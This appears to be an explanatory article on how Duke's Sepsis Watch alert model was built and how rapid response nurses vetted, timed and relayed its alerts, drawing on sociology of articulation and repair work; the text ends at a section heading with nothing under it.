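# How nurses and other staff keep hospital AI tools working: repair and articulation work as a safety barrier

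## Sepsis alerts, rapid response nurses, and the ideas of articulation and repair work

Many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and estimates who is about to become seriously ill. It often looks for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and usually produces an alert, such as a coloured card on a screen, a pop-up or a phone message. The alert helps the patient only if staff respond with tests and drugs. Sociologists who study hospitals have names for the work of responding to an alert.

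In an invented but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department at four in the afternoon, confused and breathing fast. A nurse enters her vital signs, the laboratory posts the first blood results, and at ten to five a model rates her risk of sepsis as high. Someone has to notice the alert, open her chart, check that the readings are recent, and consider whether something else explains them, such as heart failure or a missed dialysis session. They also check whether the physician has already started treatment, in which case a call would only annoy. If the alert still seems sound, they find out which physician has the patient now (the shift may have changed at five), pick a moment to phone, and argue for sepsis to someone who has examined the woman, which they may not have done themselves. The physician has to agree, or at least agree to look again, and then order tests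 and an antibiotic. A bedside nurse draws the blood, the pharmacy releases the drug, and the nurse hangs it. An hour later someone should check that all this happened, because a drug can be ordered but not given.

### Sepsis, its disputed diagnosis and the bundle

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of a sepsis tool at Duke University Hospital, Elish and Watkins describe the condition as deadly and treatable but difficult to diagnose, with much depending on an early diagnosis. No single test is conclusive. Blood cultures take a day or more to grow, and they often stay negative in patients whom clinicians treat as septic. Fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count also occur in people with pancreatitis, burns or severe flu.

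Experts also disagree about how to define sepsis. A consensus conference in 1991 defined it as a suspected infection plus at least two of four signs: abnormal temperature, fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. Those criteria catch patients early, but they also catch a great many who will be fine and may be given antibiotics they don't need. In 2016 an international task force replaced the criteria with a stricter definition, life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to infection. Critics objected that by the time an organ is failing, the best moment for treatment may have passed.

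Anyone who builds a sepsis model has to choose among competing definitions of sepsis, because the model needs past cases labelled as sepsis or not. According to DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account of the Duke tool by a co-leader of its pilot, the project team at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation worked with clinical leaders to write a definition from criteria in the hospital's electronic records. A physician who uses a different definition can therefore reject an alert that is correct by the tool's definition, without either being wrong.

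The electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to keep each patient's chart, including vital signs, laboratory results, orders and notes. A model that draws on the EHR can use only what someone has entered. It cannot take into account a patient's grey colour, or a daughter's remark that her mother is not herself, unless staff have typed it in a form the model can use.

Once staff suspect sepsis, they work through the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments with deadlines. Within three hours they should measure lactate (a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. A patient with low blood pressure or very high lactate should also get a large volume of intravenous fluid. Within six hours they should repeat the lactate test if the first result was high, and give drugs to raise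 blood pressure if fluids have not restored it. US hospitals report how often they complete the bundle on time to the federal government under a measure called SEP-1. The deadlines run from when the chart shows a suspected infection together with abnormal signs and a failing organ, or from when a clinician writes down the diagnosis. Staff who disagree about when a patient became septic may therefore also disagree about whether the hospital met the deadlines.

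### False alerts and the nurse who sifts them

How much checking an alert needs depends on how often alerts are wrong. The usual measure is positive predictive value (PPV), the number of true alerts divided by all alerts, which depends on the patients as well as the model. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not. If 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, it produces 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, a PPV of about 30%. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same model produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, a PPV of 14%.

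Staff who get many false or useless alerts tend to start ignoring all of them, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Better safe than sepsis* (Johnson and Crumlett, 2021), a guide by two nurses to running a hospital sepsis programme, lists alarm fatigue among the things that make screening difficult and presents electronic triggers and machine learning as a remedy. That hope is reasonable only where the new alerts have a higher PPV than the old ones, and a model with a PPV of 14% could easily add to the useless alerts. The guide also points out that screening is not diagnosing, though nurses may think others expect a diagnosis from them.

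Another remedy is to have a nurse screen the alerts before they reach physicians. Suppose a nurse reviews all 135 alerts from the emergency department and passes on 61, of which 36 are true and 25 false. The PPV of the alerts physicians see is then 59%, about double that of the model alone. But the nurse has also discarded four alerts about patients who did have sepsis, so the share of septic patients whose physician receives an alert falls from 80% to 72%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the physicians would have done with 135 unfiltered alerts. If they would have stopped reading them by the second week, the screening may be worthwhile despite the four missed cases. These figures are made up, and outcome studies would have to supply real ones, but any arrangement in which a nurse screens alerts involves some version of this trade-off.

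At Duke, rapid response team (RRT) nurses were the intermediaries for Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model. Hospitals set up rapid response teams so that staff anywhere in the building could call for critical care expertise before a patient's heart stopped. RRT nurses have a background in critical care and go to patients whose condition is worsening, on any ward. In some ways they are well suited to reviewing alerts, since they read charts quickly and are used to phoning physicians with unwelcome news. But reviewing alerts at a screen takes them away from other deteriorating patients, which a diagram of the software would not show.

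### Articulation work and why it is hard to see

The sociologist Anselm Strauss and three colleagues studied hospitals while chronic disease and specialised machines were splitting care among more and more departments. In their 1985 book *Social Organization of Medical Work*, they used the term "articulation work" for the work that holds such care together. Without it, they wrote, a hospital would have only "discrete and conflicting bits of accomplished work".

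*The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) defines articulation work more narrowly, as the specifics of putting tasks, and sequences and clusters of tasks, together so that work flows. It is part of a broader "articulation process", which also includes finding resources, dividing up the labour, matching people's motives to tasks and supervising. Strauss holds that the rest of this process would not continue for long without talk, which includes persuading, teaching and negotiating as well as manipulation and coercion. On this account, the phone call about the woman in the emergency department is as much a part of treating her as the antibiotic is.

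Strauss also distinguished explicit articulation work, which an organisation assigns to someone, from implicit articulation work, and gave secretaries on research projects as an example of people who do a great deal of the implicit kind without recognition. An intermediary nurse does both. A protocol may well include the duty to review alerts, but it will not include the knowledge that a particular physician listens better after finishing a procedure.

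The 1985 book acknowledges that it did not study the tactics people use to do articulation work case by case. Davina Allen, a sociologist of nursing, filled much of this gap by shadowing 40 hospital nurses in Wales. *Institutionalising emergent organisation in health and social care* (Allen, 2019) sorts what they did into three kinds of articulation.

- Temporal articulation gets things done at the right time and in the right order. A ward coordinator looks ahead to Thursday's discharges and phones the therapists now, so that their assessments are ready.
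- Integrative articulation joins up decisions that different people have made separately. A nurse rings a doctor back about a sugar infusion because another team has since decided that the patient may eat and drink.
- Material articulation makes sure that supplies are there. A coordinator on the way to a coffee break meets the pharmacist and mentions that an intravenous heart drug has run out, with a holiday weekend coming.

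None of these takes more than a few minutes, and the second clearly could have prevented harm. Allen also found that passing on information well depends little on passing on all of it. On one ward round, a nurse told the doctor that a patient was allergic to gluten, then added that the doctor probably did not need to know that. A nurse relaying a sepsis alert has to make the same kind of judgment about what the listener can use.

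Allen calls the whole activity organising work. In *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing*, a summary for nurses, Allen points out that this work has always been part of nursing but that people have lately come to see it as a distraction from patient care. A manager who holds that view will count the minutes a nurse spends on alerts as time to recover.

Much organising work is invisible work, meaning work that a result depends on but that is missing from job descriptions, records, budgets or system models. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, put the central point flatly: "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and which indicators count is open to negotiation. One process they describe is the pushing of work into the background while the worker stays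 in plain view. Everybody on a ward can see the nurse. What an EHR records of the alert, though, may be one click on "reviewed" and, some time later, a physician's order for antibiotics. The quarter of an hour between the two leaves no trace, and Allen adds that the better someone does such work, the less the people who benefit from it notice. (Making it visible has costs of its own, since managers can monitor what they can count.)

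Safety researchers describe a related gap between work as imagined, the workflow that designers and managers describe, and work as done, what staff actually do. Erik Hollnagel, whose ideas Allen takes up, argues that some systems are too complex to control fully by rule, so their safety depends on people adjusting their work to the conditions they meet. A designer might draw a sepsis workflow as four boxes: alert, review, call, treat. Tucker and Spear, in *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, describe nurses moving back and forth among assessment, planning, treatment and evaluation and changing their planned order of care, so an alert will usually arrive while a nurse is doing something else. Allen (2018) remarked in a keynote that formal organisations tend to overestimate their orderliness. Work as done is not always better than work as imagined, because staff who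 depart from a procedure may be undermining a good one rather than making up for a bad one. The two terms do not help distinguish these cases.

### Repair

Articulation work goes on in any hospital, with or without AI, but the term "repair" draws attention to the damage a new tool can do to arrangements that were working. The most cited source for the term is *Rethinking Repair*, an essay by the information scientist Steven Jackson. Jackson starts from the premise that technical and social systems are always close to falling apart, and uses "repair" for the "subtle acts of care" that maintain and transform their order and fit them to the circumstances of organisations and lives. In a shorter piece for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, Jackson concluded from this that persistence needs explaining as much as change does. If an alert system still works after three years, it is worth finding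 out who has kept it working.

A story in Jackson (2026), in *Working Relations*, shows the risk in such arrangements. The previous owner of Jackson's farm had kept a 1970s tractor running with home-made fixes, including another manufacturer's engine, and the knowledge of how to keep it going left with him. When the tractor would no longer start, it had been altered so much that the maker's own mechanic could not work out how it functioned, and the new owners sold it for parts.

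Jackson's definition, however, is too wide for sorting cases. Jackson calls repair "a facet or form of articulation work (and vice versa)", so we can't use the definition to class an act as one and not the other. Henke and Sims (2020), in *Repairing Infrastructures*, also define repair broadly, counting practices that restore a sense of normalcy or credibility, but restoring implies that something was lost. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, adopt Henke and Sims's short definition, "restoring both social and material order", and illustrate it with a bridge. Engineers mend the structure, and someone also has to mend the public's trust in it. Elish and Watkins apply the same idea to Duke. In their account, introducing an AI system breaks social structures that people must repair before the technology can work as intended, and the rapid response nurses did most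 of this repair.

Henke and Sims distinguish repair as maintenance, which protects or restores the existing order, from repair as transformation, which deliberately rearranges it. Suppose a new sepsis tool pages physicians so often that they stop answering. A nurse who holds back the weak alerts so that physicians start answering again is maintaining the old order. If the hospital instead lets nurses request the lactate test themselves, it transforms that order, because a nurse can now start the work-up before the physician joins. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala warn that transformation is not necessarily good, since it can serve people who already hold power as easily as those who do not.

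Definitions of repair vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reserves the term for the response to a specific disruption and treats maintenance, which sustains a thing before it fails, as a separate activity. Disruption is the useful criterion for hospital AI. An act is repair if it restores or rebuilds a working arrangement that the tool has disrupted, and articulation if it fits people, tasks and tools together when nothing has been disrupted.

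### Three cases

Suppose a nurse has the sepsis tool open on one screen and the EHR on another. The tool shows a high risk and a low blood pressure, but the EHR shows a normal pressure, entered six minutes ago. The nurse works out that the tool has not yet picked up the new reading and waits for the next update before deciding. This is articulation work, of the sort Allen calls integrative. *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 sources, calls the digital version "invisible digital articulation work" and includes reconciling information across platforms as an example. Nurses often do this work amid interruptions. One study in the review recorded 2,871 interruptions over 145 nursing shifts, or about 20 a shift, though that figure does not show how many involved mismatched screens. The nurse's work would become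 repair if the data feed had failed and the nurse got colleagues to agree on which screen to trust until someone fixed the feed.

In the second case, a nurse has decided that an alert is sound but waits ten minutes to phone the physician, until a trauma patient is stable. Choosing when to call is temporal articulation. Here it is also a way of doing repair, because the sepsis tool has unsettled the customs about what nurses may say to physicians. Nurses have always phoned physicians about what they saw at the bedside. With the tool, the nurse reports a computer's estimate about a patient the physician has examined, which comes close to proposing a diagnosis, by custom the physician's role. A well-timed, tactful call conveys the information and leaves the physician's authority intact. This is mostly the maintaining kind of repair, although a hospital where such calls become routine has gained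 a channel between nurses and physicians that it did not have before.

In the third case, the tool requires a fresh set of vital signs before the nurse can close an alert, and a busy nurse copies in the set from an hour ago. This is a workaround, because it gets past a required step and leaves that step in place for the next person. Sun and colleagues count workarounds as articulation work, with some reason, since nurses often resort to them when a system does not fit the clinical situation. One of the interview studies they draw on traces workarounds to professional needs that the system does not meet. But copying old vital signs removes a check that may have been there to catch a patient who has got worse in the past hour, whereas reconciling two screens adds a check that the specification lacks. An assessment of whether nurses' unrecorded work makes a tool safer has to count the two separately.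 It would be repair if the nurse complained about the required step and the hospital redesigned it.

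## Sepsis Watch as its builders designed and documented it

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had tried a simpler automatic warning, and nurses cancelled most of its alerts. The warning used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, which compares six or seven routine measurements with their normal ranges and combines them into one number. Duke built the score into its EHR in 2015. When a patient's score crossed a set level, a pop-up appeared for the patient's nurse.

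### The pop-up and what the team learned from it

*Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019) compared 42,402 patients from the year before the alert with 42,920 from a year after it, at Duke's academic hospital and a community hospital. Patients were about as likely as before to die or need a transfer to intensive care. The adjusted hazard ratios, where 1 means no change, were 0.94 and 0.90, with confidence intervals running from a modest benefit to a slight harm. The pop-up alert fired 175,357 times, about four times per patient in the later group, and nurses generally ignored it. A death or transfer followed within 12 hours of 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital.

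Sources differ on what share of the pop-ups nurses cancelled. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), the builders' account of how they won the trust of staff, reports 86% and adds that the pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients. An earlier paper on the model, *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (Futoma, Hariharan and Heller, 2017), reports 63.4% and attributes the cancellations to poor training, low specificity and alarm fatigue. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from counting different periods. A nurse who had just checked the patient would also cancel the pop-up, so a cancellation doesn't prove neglect. But about 44 of every 45 pop-ups led to nothing serious within 12 hours, which gave nurses little reason to pay attention to them.

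The team concluded that it had to change who received the alerts. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the fullest description of the project, explain that frontline staff tired of alerts might be the wrong people to receive new ones. The old pop-ups had also gone to nurses, but the new alert would go to a rapid response team (RRT) nurse whose duties included looking at it, instead of interrupting a bedside nurse in the middle of other work. The RRT nurse would then phone the physician. The clinicians on the team favoured RRT nurses partly because earlier studies had found that rapid response teams speed up treatment and improve delivery of the sepsis bundle. According to DIHI, the nurses came from the cardiac intensive care unit's rapid response team.

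Duke had a second reason to involve a nurse, besides alarm fatigue. Its clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came after someone had recognised the sepsis, because nobody followed up. Better prediction alone would not prevent those failures. The figures from before the launch fit the clinicians' belief. Among 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018, 90% had blood cultures within three hours and 77% had a lactate test, but only 62% got antibiotics in time, and only 51% got all three.

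The team started in the emergency department because more than half of the sepsis in Duke's admissions data appeared within 12 hours of a patient's arrival there. This made the nurse's job harder because RRT nurses had had little contact with emergency physicians until then and would now be phoning them several times a shift.

### The model and the sepsis criteria

Sepsis Watch runs two separate calculations. The first is the deep learning model, a recurrent neural network that reads a patient's data in time order and keeps a running summary of the earlier data. It uses 86 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and earlier illnesses, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1 every hour. The team trained it to estimate whether a patient would meet Duke's sepsis criteria within the next four hours.

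Hospital measurements come at irregular times, but a recurrent network normally needs evenly spaced ones. The researchers therefore added a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a likely curve through scattered readings and estimates how uncertain that curve is between them. The version that went live left out the Gaussian process because it took a lot of engineering and added little accuracy. The published tests were therefore of a slightly different model from the one the nurses first used.

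Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, illustrate what the team hoped for with a 37-year-old woman who deteriorated after heart surgery. Run on her past data, the model detected sepsis 17 hours before she received antibiotics. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, give the overall results. With an allowance of three alarms an hour, the model caught 10.5 of the 17.9 sepsis cases that occurred on an average day, against 5.8 for a score based on the 1991 criteria and 3.0 for NEWS. A random forest, an older and simpler kind of machine learning, caught 10.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from using machine learning at all, and the deep learning version added less than half a patient a day. (Several of the researchers are named inventors of the model, which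 Duke licensed to a company, Cohere Med.)

The second calculation checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the sepsis criteria. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues define these as at least two of the four signs from 1991, at least one sign of a failing organ, and an order for a blood culture. Clinicians order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so by the time a patient meets the criteria, somebody in the department has probably already thought of infection. A high score from the model can also partly reflect the physician's own suspicion, because the model's inputs include antibiotics given and lactate tests done. This is one reason a nurse may phone a physician about a risk the physician has already recognized.

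The clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value (PPV) and accepted a model whose scores could not be explained. They reasoned that the treatment bundle for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause. A nurse therefore receives a score and some patient data that clinicians chose for display, but no explanation of why the patient scored high.

### From coloured card to treatment

During the pilot, one RRT nurse at a time carried a tablet and handed it over at the end of each 12-hour shift. Patients arriving in the emergency department appeared on the tablet in a list called Triage. Those who met the sepsis criteria had black cards, those with risk scores above 60% had red cards, and both went to the top of the list. The nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card.

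If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a list called Treatment. Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* describes timers that then started for the three-hour and six-hour deadlines. Otherwise, the card went to Monitoring if the patient needed further evaluation, or to Screened if not. Emergency department staff took the blood and gave the drugs, while the nurse watched the list for missing items and wrote a note in the EHR so that the admitting physician could finish the bundle. The four-list version dates from January 2019. The first version had three lists and a "snooze" that hid a patient for 12 hours. The team removed the snooze so that every patient stayed visible.

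The emergency physicians did not see the application at all. For them, Sepsis Watch was a phone call.

The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis, and no patient could go on the Treatment list until the attending had reviewed and confirmed the case. The builders wanted to respect physicians' authority over their patients, so they also called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the words "artificial intelligence" with staff. Leaving diagnosis to physicians also suited their legal aim, since they had worked with regulatory officials to make sure the software counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

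As written, this workflow required the nurse to phone about every flagged patient, so it did not filter alerts, even though the nurse's stated purpose was to screen them and so reduce alarm fatigue. Physicians would be spared pop-ups and repeat alerts about the same patient, and would hear from a colleague who could answer questions, but they would still hear about every flagged patient. Duke's written rule did not allow a nurse to relay only selected alerts, as the nurse does in the earlier invented example with 135 alerts.

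### How many calls, and how many false alarms

In the trial run before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk. If the two groups didn't overlap, nurses following the rule would make about 21 first calls a day. That is about one every 70 minutes, day and night, or ten or eleven per shift, plus follow-up calls about unfinished bundles.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* reports a PPV of 20% for the model at the 60% threshold. This figure applies only to the seven red cards among the day's 21 calls, because only red cards are based on the risk score. A black card appears when the patient already meets the criteria, so it is not a prediction. For seven red cards, a PPV of 20% means 1.4 true alarms and 5.6 false ones, so about a quarter of the day's calls would concern a patient who did not go on to meet the criteria.

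Even this assumes the 20% is a share of patients, which it probably isn't. *The Human Body is a Black Box* does not define the unit, but Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, working with the same model, counted alarms. They divided each hospital stay into 12-hour windows, took the highest score in each, and counted a high score as correct only if sepsis began immediately after that window. A patient whose score stays high for a day and a half without sepsis counts as three false alarms. A patient who becomes septic after two windows of high scores contributes one false alarm and one true one.

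Both effects make the PPV lower per alarm than per patient. Suppose seven patients turn red, two of them develop sepsis after one alarm each, and the other five produce eight alarms. The PPV is then 20% per alarm (two of ten) and 29% per patient (two of seven). Since the nurse's first call is about a patient, the figure of five or six false alarms a day is more likely too high than too low.

The team agreed on a ceiling of four high-risk alerts an hour as a suitable load for one nurse, but this does not describe an ordinary day either. It would allow 96 alerts a day, when only about seven patients were at high risk. It is also inconsistent with a PPV of 20%. A fifth of 96 is 19 correct alerts, but only 14.4 patients a day developed sepsis in the 2018 emergency department data on which Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues tested the model. If the 20% comes from similar data, there can have been at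 most 72 alerts a day at the 60% threshold, or three an hour.

The figure of 14 black cards a day is also uncertain. In the six months of data from before the launch, 2,593 patients who had come through the emergency department developed sepsis, also about 14 a day, but only about half of them developed it while still there. If the trial run counted the others too, the emergency physicians could expect closer to 15 calls a day than 21.

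All of these counts use Duke's criteria as the ground truth for sepsis. No PPV in the project's papers accounts for alerts that physicians reject because they define sepsis differently.

### The planned human effort

The builders estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year. The real total was higher, because the estimate leaves out the statistics students, medical students and clinical fellows who did part of the work. The estimate came from internal accounting and covers getting the tool into use. There is no separate figure for the nurses' time once it was running, but that could easily exceed 8,000 hours. If a nurse spent 20 minutes on each of 21 flagged patients a day, including follow-up, the work would take seven hours daily and pass that total in a little over three years.

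As part of the technical preparation, the system ran silently for three months from August 2018, receiving live data without showing its output to frontline staff. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check the threshold. They had instructions to contact the treating team if they found a patient who needed immediate help.

Much of the remaining work was building relationships among staff. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week connecting RRT nurses, emergency nurses, emergency physicians and the hospital doctors who take over admitted patients. The statisticians and developers mostly stayed out of this work, and clinicians who had helped design the tool promoted it to their peers. RRT nurses were trained in person, with a refresher on sepsis and practice on a test version filled with made-up patients. During the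 first two weeks of use, project staff also trained them one to one on their shifts.

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. Its first user was a rapid response team (RRT) nurse who had helped design it. The tablet that ran the application also held the emergency clinicians' phone numbers and a map of their department. The emergency department's medical director had told physicians to expect calls from then, but some did not know about the calls in the first few weeks, and the directors had to explain again.

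A governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders met monthly and approved changes. Its weekly reports covered how many new patients were on the Triage list, how long they stayed there, how many moved to Treatment, and how many got each part of the three-hour bundle on time. None of the measures covered the nurse's phone calls, including their number, their length or how often the physician disagreed.

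Duke also created a full-time post for someone to work with frontline staff and act as liaison among the departments affected by the new workflow, from nursing leadership to staff education. This made articulation work, in Strauss's sense, an explicit, paid job. The post covered coordination among departments, but the nurse still had to coordinate individual alerts with patients' charts and busy physicians.

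### What the written workflow left open

The documented workflow differs most from practice in what happens before the nurse phones the physician. On paper, the nurse sees a red card, phones, and reports the risk category. In practice, nurses opened the patient's chart first so that they could answer the physician's questions, and the builders acknowledge that this "was not a step articulated by the design team" before the launch. But *Leveraging Deep Learning and Rapid Response Team Nurses to Improve Sepsis Management* (Sendak, Bedoya and colleagues, 2018), an abstract from some months earlier, describes RRT nurses reviewing the record, examining the patient and talking to the covering nurses and physicians. Either the final workflow left out these steps or the builders later forgot that they had written them down. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation now lists a chart review and a short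 bedside assessment as steps at one Duke hospital for a newer tool that predicts deterioration in general.

The documents also differ on how much of the treatment the nurse was meant to deliver. The 2018 abstract describes a plan for two three-month phases that would move more and more tasks from emergency clinicians to RRT nurses. In the trial registration, as copied in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the rapid response team monitors patients and delivers sepsis treatment. In the later papers, the nurse works by phone and emergency staff deliver all the treatment. A hospital copying Sepsis Watch could therefore staff it quite differently depending on which document it followed.

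Other gaps appeared within weeks. In the first workflow, the RRT nurse phoned a charge nurse, who managed incoming patients and was supposed to tell the bedside nurse what was outstanding. That did not work well enough, so the team had the RRT nurse call the bedside nurse directly, for example about an antibiotic that a physician had ordered but nobody had given. It was also not always clear which physician was covering a patient, so the team adopted an EHR function that shows whom to call first.

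The published workflow has no instructions for a nurse who can't reach the physician by phone, or who still thinks the patient is septic after the physician disagrees. The attending decides, and the papers describe no route to a second opinion. They also set no time limit for the first call, although the same nurse might be at a cardiac arrest several floors away when a card turns red. Because the builders knew that RRT nurses had to switch tasks at short notice, they designed the screens for tablets and phones. A nurse can see the red card during the arrest, but someone still has to call the physician.

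## What observation and interviews found the Duke nurses doing

Duke's written workflow required a nurse to phone the physician about every red or black card but gave almost no guidance on how to make the call. Two groups of researchers studied what nurses did in practice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed and interviewed staff before the launch and during the pilot, and a Duke team interviewed nurses and emergency physicians in early 2019.

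### The fieldwork and its weak points

*The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) covers the months before the launch. It draws on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit, where the RRT nurses are based. There were no calls to observe yet, so the paper is evidence of what people hoped for and feared. *The Human Body is a Black Box*, by Sendak and colleagues including Elish, reports a total of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. *Repairing Innovation*, the 2020 report by Elish and Watkins, apparently comes from the same fieldwork. The three publications largely share one researcher's notes, so agreement among them is weak confirmation.

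In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) individually interviewed eight RRT nurses and seven emergency department attending physicians, whom they recruited between January and April 2019. One researcher met each participant in person, went through the workflow step by step, and asked what helped and what got in the way. The interviews averaged 35 minutes, so the study is based on less than nine hours of interviews, probably less than five of them with nurses.

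Neither group was independent of the project. Five of the nine researchers on the interview study had also co-written the builders' account of Sepsis Watch, and the participants' own department leaders invited them to take part. Elish had separate foundation funding, but the developers had asked for Elish's help, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article on the 2020 report. A project lead also commented on a draft of the 2018 paper.

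Four of the 15 people in the interview study had helped design the tool, and Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their findings too favourable. Three of the four were nurses, which makes it harder to interpret one of the study's main contrasts, that nurses thought better of the tool than physicians did. The published quotations give only job titles, so readers can't tell whether the most favourable ones came from those three nurses. These are reasons to discount the praise, but they matter less for the many complaints or for the small habits that nurses described, which nobody had much reason to invent.

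These interviews can show that a habit existed but not how common it was, since "some nurses" in a sample of eight might be two people. The fieldwork also covers only one hospital, although Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists the tool's later expansion to Duke Regional Hospital. Elish considers the close tailoring to one emergency department a key to the tool's success, so the same habits may not appear elsewhere.

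### Phoning strangers about patients out of sight

An RRT nurse normally goes to a bedside because somebody has called for help. With Sepsis Watch, the nurse sat in another part of the hospital and phoned a senior emergency physician who had not asked for help. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), a reprinted magazine article about the report, quotes one nurse's first reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" A nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the emergency physicians "don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do."

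The arrangement changed who could bring up a diagnosis. A nurse now asked an attending physician, who might have 16 years in the job, whether they had thought of sepsis. The physician still decided every case, and the nurse could not order even a blood test, so Hao goes too far in describing the arrangement as a complete reversal of the usual chain of command.

The nurse was also at a disadvantage because the physician, or a resident (a doctor in training) working under the physician, had seen the patient and the nurse had not. A bedside nurse who phones a physician, by contrast, can describe mottled skin or laboured breathing that the physician has not seen.

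Some of the trouble was predictable before the launch. A physician told Elish that many doctors fear machine learning will threaten their autonomy and associate it with "algorithmic or robot-based medicine". Physicians also worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool without training for it. The project's leaders knew that the project depended on trust, but nobody knew how to ensure it. The builders later presented calling the system a "tool" as one way they respected physicians' judgment, but Elish, writing closer to the time, describes the choice of word as unintentional.

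Hao reports that head nurses held informal pizza parties to get their colleagues interested in the tool, and that project leads regularly reported its impact to the hospital's clinical leadership, who then helped ease its adoption. These efforts could make nurses willing to call and managers willing to back them, but they did less to prepare the physicians the nurses called.

Nurses also had to deal with disagreement about whether the emergency department had a sepsis problem. Elish and Watkins found that managers saw the department as the focal point for sepsis, while its physicians did not consider sepsis a priority there and complained that the tool hindered their professional discretion. Hao adds that physicians were more occupied with the emergencies in front of them, such as broken bones and severe mental illness. Yet a physician told Sandhu and colleagues that in the emergency department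 "all we think about all the time is sepsis", and another told Elish that it was "always on the front burner".

These statements are compatible, because physicians could think about sepsis constantly and therefore see no need for a programme to improve how they treated it. Several told Sandhu and colleagues that attending physicians at large academic hospitals were particularly good at recognising and treating sepsis. Yet before the launch, only about half of the department's septic patients had received all the measured care on time. A physician sees one patient at a time and could easily miss a shortfall that appears only in the department's totals.

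### Vetting: reading the chart and waiting for data

Nurses did three kinds of work between the card and the treatment. They vetted alerts by checking them against other information and judging whether they were ready to pass on. They brokered by timing and wording their calls so that the physician would listen. They translated the coloured card into reasons that a clinician could weigh. These tasks overlapped, since reading the chart helped with all of them.

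Nurses opened the patient's chart before each call, an unplanned habit that one interviewee called "due diligence". A nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the routine began with the patient's current complaint and past illnesses, then moved on to laboratory values, vital signs and medications. The nurse paid most attention to the notes that emergency staff were writing. Some nurses were more comfortable with the chart than with the tool's display and combined information from both.

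The notes are a sensible place to look because the model does not search them, and they can explain why the data it does use looks alarming. Suppose a man with chronic lung disease arrives breathing fast, with a high white cell count. His notes might record that he gets this breathless every winter and has spent the past three days on steroids, which raise the count. One physician named flare-ups of lung disease as a typical false alarm.

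It is less clear whether nurses could act on such knowledge by dropping an alert. Sandhu and colleagues credit the nurses with reducing alarm fatigue by "screening the patients first". But the original rule did not let nurses skip calls, and none of the nurses they quote describes skipping one. Duke later relaxed the rule for patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. The vetting described in the interviews affected when nurses called and what they said. If nurses also dropped alerts they thought were wrong, they had a reason not to tell an interviewer from the project.

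Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they delayed calls. They felt uncomfortable assessing high-risk patients on minimal information, and often waited for more to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to phone. Waiting works against the tool's purpose, which is early warning. Sandhu and colleagues report that the model predicts well even in the first hour after a patient arrives, when the chart has the least in it. The model estimated the risk of sepsis in the next four hours, so a nurse who waited an hour for blood results could use up a quarter of the warning time.

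Sandhu and colleagues call these "human-made delays" and want later versions of the programme to address them through training or workflow design, to protect patients. They may be right, but waiting can also be good judgment. A nurse who phones with only a colour to report will probably get a dismissive answer, and may get less of a hearing when calling about the next patient. Waiting for the blood results might also settle the matter. The interviews don't give how long each nurse waited, what information arrived in the meantime, or when treatment began, so we can't tell from them whether waiting did harm.

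Sendak and colleagues write that the nurses became experts at evaluating sepsis remotely, putting digital data in context without seeing the patient. This claim comes from observation and interviews, and nobody compared the nurses' judgments with patient outcomes, though it is plausible that people who do this several times a shift get better at it. After watching clinicians at work and analysing how they used the tool over time, Sendak and colleagues also concluded that the nurses may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted with experience.

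### Brokering: when to call, and how to begin

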